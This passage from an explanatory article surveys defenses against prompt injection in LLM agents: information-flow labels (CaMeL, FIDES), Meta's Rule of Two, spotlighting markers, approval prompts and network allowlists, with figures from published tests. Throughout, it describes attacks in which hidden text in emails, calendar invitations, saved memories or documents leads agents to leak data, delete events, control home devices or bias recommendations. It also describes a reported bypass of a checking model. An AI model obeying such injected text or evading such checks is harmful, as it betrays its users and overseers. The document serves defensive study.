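Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, loses much less. Its plan can declare in advance that it will rely on a particular piece of untrusted data, such as a bill's contents. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked Randori to make a payment based on a file's contents, and the attacker had changed the file.

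### Where labels get lost

The protection works only while data keeps its labels. Garby and colleagues found that when a secret caused a program to skip a step, CaMeL could lose track of the secret because the skipped step left no record. CaMeL also retried failed programs using ordinary code that did not track data, so information could pass from one attempt to the next without a label. Garby and colleagues designed their own system to track both of these flows, and used a proof checker to verify that it does.

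Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent collected data from one agent and passed a summary to a second. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinator put the summary, including the attacker's text, into its instructions to the second agent, which treated all of it as a trusted request from its user.

The repair sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The repair reduced the number of tasks completed, though by less with stronger models. CaMeL's policy checks were off in all of these runs.

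The table summarizes the main AgentDojo results.

| System and source of the figures | Attack success, without and with the defense | Tasks completed, without and with the defense | Attacks adapted to the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same | Yes, in a separate test |
| Progent, Ma and Schmid | 31.5%, 3.8% | 70%, 61% | No |
| ClawGuard, Zhao and colleagues | 0 to 3.1%, 0% | Measured only on other benchmarks | No |
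| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | 152 attacks, 0 attacks | 84%, 50% | No |
| CaMeL, Ma and Schmid | 31.5%, 0% | 70%, 30% | No |

The rows come from different models and test setups, so small differences between them mean little. Progent can let an agent act on what it has read if the rules permit the call, whereas CaMeL and FIDES often block the call because of where the data came from, which helps explain the large difference in completed tasks.

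### The Agents Rule of Two

A team that cannot rebuild its agent around labels can still decide which powers to combine. Meta proposed a rule for this in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
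- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to agents that can do harm without sending data out. A team can apply the rule to a design before writing any code.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads strangers' posts and can publish replies may spread an attacker's message even if it has no private data. The rule also applies to each session, so a team that splits a task across two sessions must keep the attacker's text from reaching the second in a summary or saved note. Peters-Gill and colleagues' coordinator let such text pass from one agent to another.

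### Asking a person

When the rules cannot determine whether a tool call is legitimate, a person must decide whether to allow it. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of rule updates loosened the rules and so needed human approval, but this figure does not measure how often a user would be interrupted during a task.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents using ClawGuard on three benchmarks of ordinary work without attacks. The agents kept 87.4% of their original task completion when the harness refused every call that needed approval, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. Approvals made the most difference in web browsing, raising the figure from 78.5% to 91.7%, because web tasks involve more unfamiliar pages.

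There is much less evidence on whether people read what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 93% of requests, but this does not show whether they read them, because most requests are legitimate and careful users would approve them too. A better measure would be how often people refuse a harmful request mixed in with many harmless ones. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to "confirmation fatigue", but they did not measure it.

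Shi and colleagues found that 1.0% of attacks succeeded when the harness approved every loosening of Progent's rules, and none did when a person reviewed the rules. They assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject, for instance, unrestricted permission to send money. The difference was small because Progent's initial rules had already blocked most attacks, so little depended on the reviewer. With a fixed list that puts the email tool under `ask`, blocking an attack that uses the tool would depend entirely on the reviewer.

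An approval should also apply only to what the person saw. In Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw, trusted software computes a fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient, the channel and the data to be sent. The component that performs the action recomputes the fingerprint and refuses if anything has changed or if the approval has already been used. A misled agent therefore cannot get a harmless email approved and then change the address, but the check does not help if the person approves a harmful email.

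### Summarizing the complaint, then answering it

The support assistant's two most common requests need very different permissions.

| Tool | "Summarize this message" | "Reply and explain the delay" |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | This message | This message |
| Look up orders | No | This customer's order |
| Open web pages | No | The tracking page for that order |
| Send email | No | One reply, to the address on the order |
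| Run code | No | No |
| Issue refunds | No | No |
| Delete messages | No | No |

The assistant only needs read access to write the summary. It processes untrusted text and can see private data, but it cannot change anything or contact anyone, so it satisfies Meta's rule. The harness blocks any attempt to send email, and the employee gets the summary without answering a prompt.

The complaint may also ask for a reply, as ordinary complaints do. The assistant can mention this in its summary, but because the request comes from the message, it does not authorize the assistant to send anything. If the employee, who has the authority to request a reply, then asks for one, the harness creates new rules and starts a new session.

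The reply combines all three of Meta's properties, so the company restricts each one. The harness finds the order and takes the recipient's address from it instead of letting the model choose one. Because the attacker may be the customer at that address, the assistant can look up only that customer's order. The new session contains nothing from other customers' messages, so the assistant has none of their details to reveal.

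The employee then sees the recipient and the full text, and the harness sends exactly that text once the employee approves it. The employee still has to check that the reply does not promise anything the company has not agreed to.

At night, nobody is there to approve replies, so the company borrows FIDES's idea of a restricted answer instead of letting the assistant write freely to customers. A quarantined model reads each message and chooses one of four categories: late parcel, damaged goods, change of address or other. For a late parcel, ordinary software sends a prepared reply with the tracking status filled in. For the rest, the software sends an acknowledgment and leaves the message for the morning. The hidden passage can still make the model choose the wrong category, and a customer then receives the wrong prepared reply.

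## What the limits on agents cannot reach

Sending the wrong prepared reply does little harm, but no allowlist or permission rule would have prevented it. The model misread a message it was supposed to read, and the software then acted as the company had configured it. Limits on an agent restrict what a misled model can do next, but they do not stop hidden text from misleading it, and some of the resulting damage comes from actions the rules allow.

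### A marker that the model can ignore

CSP is strongest when the browser refuses every script that lacks the right nonce. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a marker on untrusted text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of marker in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. One puts a symbol before and after the text, another puts a symbol between all the words, and the third encodes the text in a form the model can decode. The developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

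The attacks were simple instructions to answer with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols around a document roughly halved the attacks' success rate, putting them between the words reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding the document reduced it to zero. Hines and colleagues still advised against putting symbols only around the document, partly because an attacker who learned the symbol could use it too. They suggested that developers change the marker at random, which is also how a nonce prevents forgery.

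The browser enforces the nonce, whereas a marked instruction still reaches the model, which may follow it. Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting with adaptive attacks and saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it. This suggests attackers had little need to forge the marker.

Model developers also use tags to show whether text came from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how much these tags matter inside a model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on identical passages with different tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a gardening conversation that included the model's own reasoning.

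The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's text. The model was evidently identifying the passages by their style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most.

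The gardening test used one small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues argue that models with good benchmark scores have mostly memorized familiar attacks, which would explain why new attacks often work. The probe results are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it.

### The confusable deputy

David C reaches a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data apart. Some ARM processors similarly tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation. Language models lack this distinction, and developers have tried to add it by detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking the data.

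David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on it, and should consider not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

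Most limits on agents are more like CSP's rules on outgoing traffic than its rules on scripts, because they apply after the attacker's text has taken effect. Weichselbaum and colleagues thought the outgoing rules offered little protection, since a running script can send data out of a page in other ways. An agent's builder can often close off more of these routes, because a web page normally has to let visitors follow links, while code in a sandbox can often run with no network access. In the Silent Egress experiment, the allowlist stopped every transfer even though the model tried to send the secret every time.

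### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Builders can recover part of what is missing by moving the check out of the model. In CaMeL, the model that plans the task never sees outside text, and ordinary software labels each piece of data with its source. Microsoft likewise recommends that developers use information-flow control to keep untrusted data from influencing an agent's planning. These labels resemble a nonce much more than a marker in a prompt does, because software attaches them and blocks the tool call if they are wrong.

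A nonce is easier to use, however, because a site's developers know which scripts they wrote. A user who asks an agent to pay an attached bill does not know in advance what the bill contains, and the tasks FIDES blocked included some of this kind. The labels also control only actions, so the model that reads the bill can still report the wrong amount.

David C relays a simpler rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The support assistant already follows this rule when it looks up only the order of the customer it is answering. A company can enforce the rule without tracking every value, but only if it knows who wrote the text.

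### Harm that needs no outgoing connection

Suppose the hidden passage in the complaint makes the assistant report that a colleague has already promised the customer a full refund. The employee believes the summary and issues the refund. The assistant had only read access and sent nothing, so every limit worked as designed. The company could set up the harness to show the refund record from the company's database beside the summary, but it cannot do this for every claim a summary might contain.

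*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated several such harms in Google's Gemini assistants. In tests on their own accounts, the researchers put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and Gemini followed them when a user asked an ordinary question about those items. Some of the 14 attacks stole data or streamed video of the user, but others made Gemini give abusive answers, promote an investment, delete a calendar event, open a window or turn on a boiler.

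Google had tried to isolate the parts of the system. Only a central model could start another agent, and each agent kept its working material private. But the central model read the calendar agent's output, including text from the invitation, and it could start the agent that controlled the home. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness in their coordinating agent.

The researchers reported the attacks in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected text. Confirmations can stop a deletion or an opened window, and the address rules can stop some leaks and phishing links. An abusive or false answer involves no action to confirm and often no address to check, so only the classifiers apply.

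Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats high to critical before mitigation and very low to medium with mitigations in place. These ratings use a scale adapted from the car industry and do not measure how often attacks succeed.

Confirmations also depend on the user's attention. Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and one permission prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People may pay more attention to a rare question about opening a window than to one of many prompts in a coding session, but the result is still a reason not to rely on approval alone.

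### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations, so an injection can keep working after the session ends. Microsoft (2026) found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to exploit this for advertising. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or sent similar links by email. A click opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

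These were real businesses, including a security vendor, and some of the prompts concerned health and finance. Microsoft found the prompts by reviewing links in email over 60 days, so it counted attempts, not altered memories. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time. The damage from such an attack is a biased recommendation weeks later, so it can work without any data leaving the assistant.

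The request also arrives as the user's own message. A design that treats all user requests as trusted would accept it, even though a company wrote it and the user may never have read it. Microsoft's protections include filters for known injections, separation of outside content from the user's instructions, and settings that let users inspect and delete saved memories. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in Copilot. But users who do not know anything is wrong have little reason to check their saved memories.

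An ordinary document can preserve injected instructions, just as an agent's memory can. In July 2026, Willison described Håkon Måløy's finding that Copilot in Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, where they might take effect again. Microsoft had had 144 days to respond, but no fix covered the whole class of attack.

### Where network limits help

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examined what happens when a web application passes a model's output to its older components. The model usually does not create the flaw. It gives an outsider a new way to reach one that already exists, such as a database that accepts any query. The paper finds network limits useful for three classes of attack and less useful for three others:

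| Attack | What goes wrong | What network limits can do |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | A tool fetches an internal address for an outsider | Block the request |
| XML external entities | A program reading an XML file loads a resource named in it | Block requests to internal services |
| Command injection | A tool runs a command that an outsider has influenced | Restrict what the command can contact |
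| SQL injection | The database runs a harmful query | Little |
| XSS | The user's browser runs script from the model's answer | Little |
| Insecure direct object reference | The application returns a record without checking who may see it | Little |

In the first three, the attack often needs the server to contact something it should not. Even there, network limits do not prevent all harm, because an injected command can still delete local files. The other three use connections the application needs, such as the one to its own database, where a firewall cannot distinguish a harmful query from a proper one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend read-only database accounts and checks on the queries the model writes. For XSS, they recommend escaping or sanitizing the model's answer before the browser displays it.

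The last class includes a documented case in which a shop's chatbot gave a stranger other customers' email and delivery addresses. The chatbot looked up any order number without checking whose order it was. Because the stranger was the one using the chatbot, the data left in its normal answer. The fix is to check whether the user is allowed to see the record.

The network rules also have to cover internal addresses. A list designed to keep data from reaching outsiders may leave those addresses open, as Claude Code's proxy does by default.

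Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argued for these network limits but did not test them. They tested an allowlist written into the model's instructions, using a concert-information assistant that could fetch URLs. The list stopped all the attacks that users typed directly. When the attack was in a stored concert review, it succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in all ten trials with the list and in six of ten without it. It never succeeded against the other six models with the list in place.

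The increase from six to ten could be chance, especially since each set of ten trials ran in one conversation. The ten failures still show that an allowlist in a prompt has the same weakness as a marker. If the harness or the network had enforced the same list, the review could not have changed it.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a 99% effective defense is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. Used correctly, parameterized queries prevent SQL injection completely, and a developer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. If parameterized queries were only 99% effective, Willison argues, no online service that relies on a SQL database would be safe.

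The remaining 1% matters because attackers can repeat their attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure, as SQL injection does, and settles for lowering the risk. Even with a cure, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw became known, and became rare only after better defaults spread. David C also points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice them early. A defense that makes most attempts fail gives the company more chances to notice them.

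Where Microsoft has no fixed barrier, it also uses less certain measures, such as detecting injected text. OpenAI expects rapid countermeasures to reduce the risk over time and compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder called that comparison misleading.

Willison reported in June 2026 that about 2,000 people had sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 without extracting its secret. He took this as a sign that training against injection works, but still advised against using a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

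In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode, in which a separate model checks Claude Code's actions, would have caught 89% of the dangerous commands in its test with paid developers. In another evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It relied on a trap in downloaded files instead of instructions for the model to obey, so it was not a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malicious program. Rehberger recommended a sandbox with restricted network access, which would limit the damage from either kind of attack.

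Willison accepts some incomplete defenses. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, which does not address false answers or memory, because its limits on outgoing data do not depend on a model's judgment. CSP would also fail a 99% test. Even Google's strict policies let a good share of the reported bugs through, but they were useful because they caught mistakes that escaping had missed.

The value of a partial defense therefore depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If refunds have a low cap, a filter that stops 99% of fraudulent requests prevents most of the loss. If one successful attack exposes the whole customer database, the same filter is not enough, and the company needs a fixed limit on what the assistant can read or send. The company often can't set such a limit on false answers, so it has to accept partial protection or keep the model out of decisions where a wrong answer would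 do too much harm.
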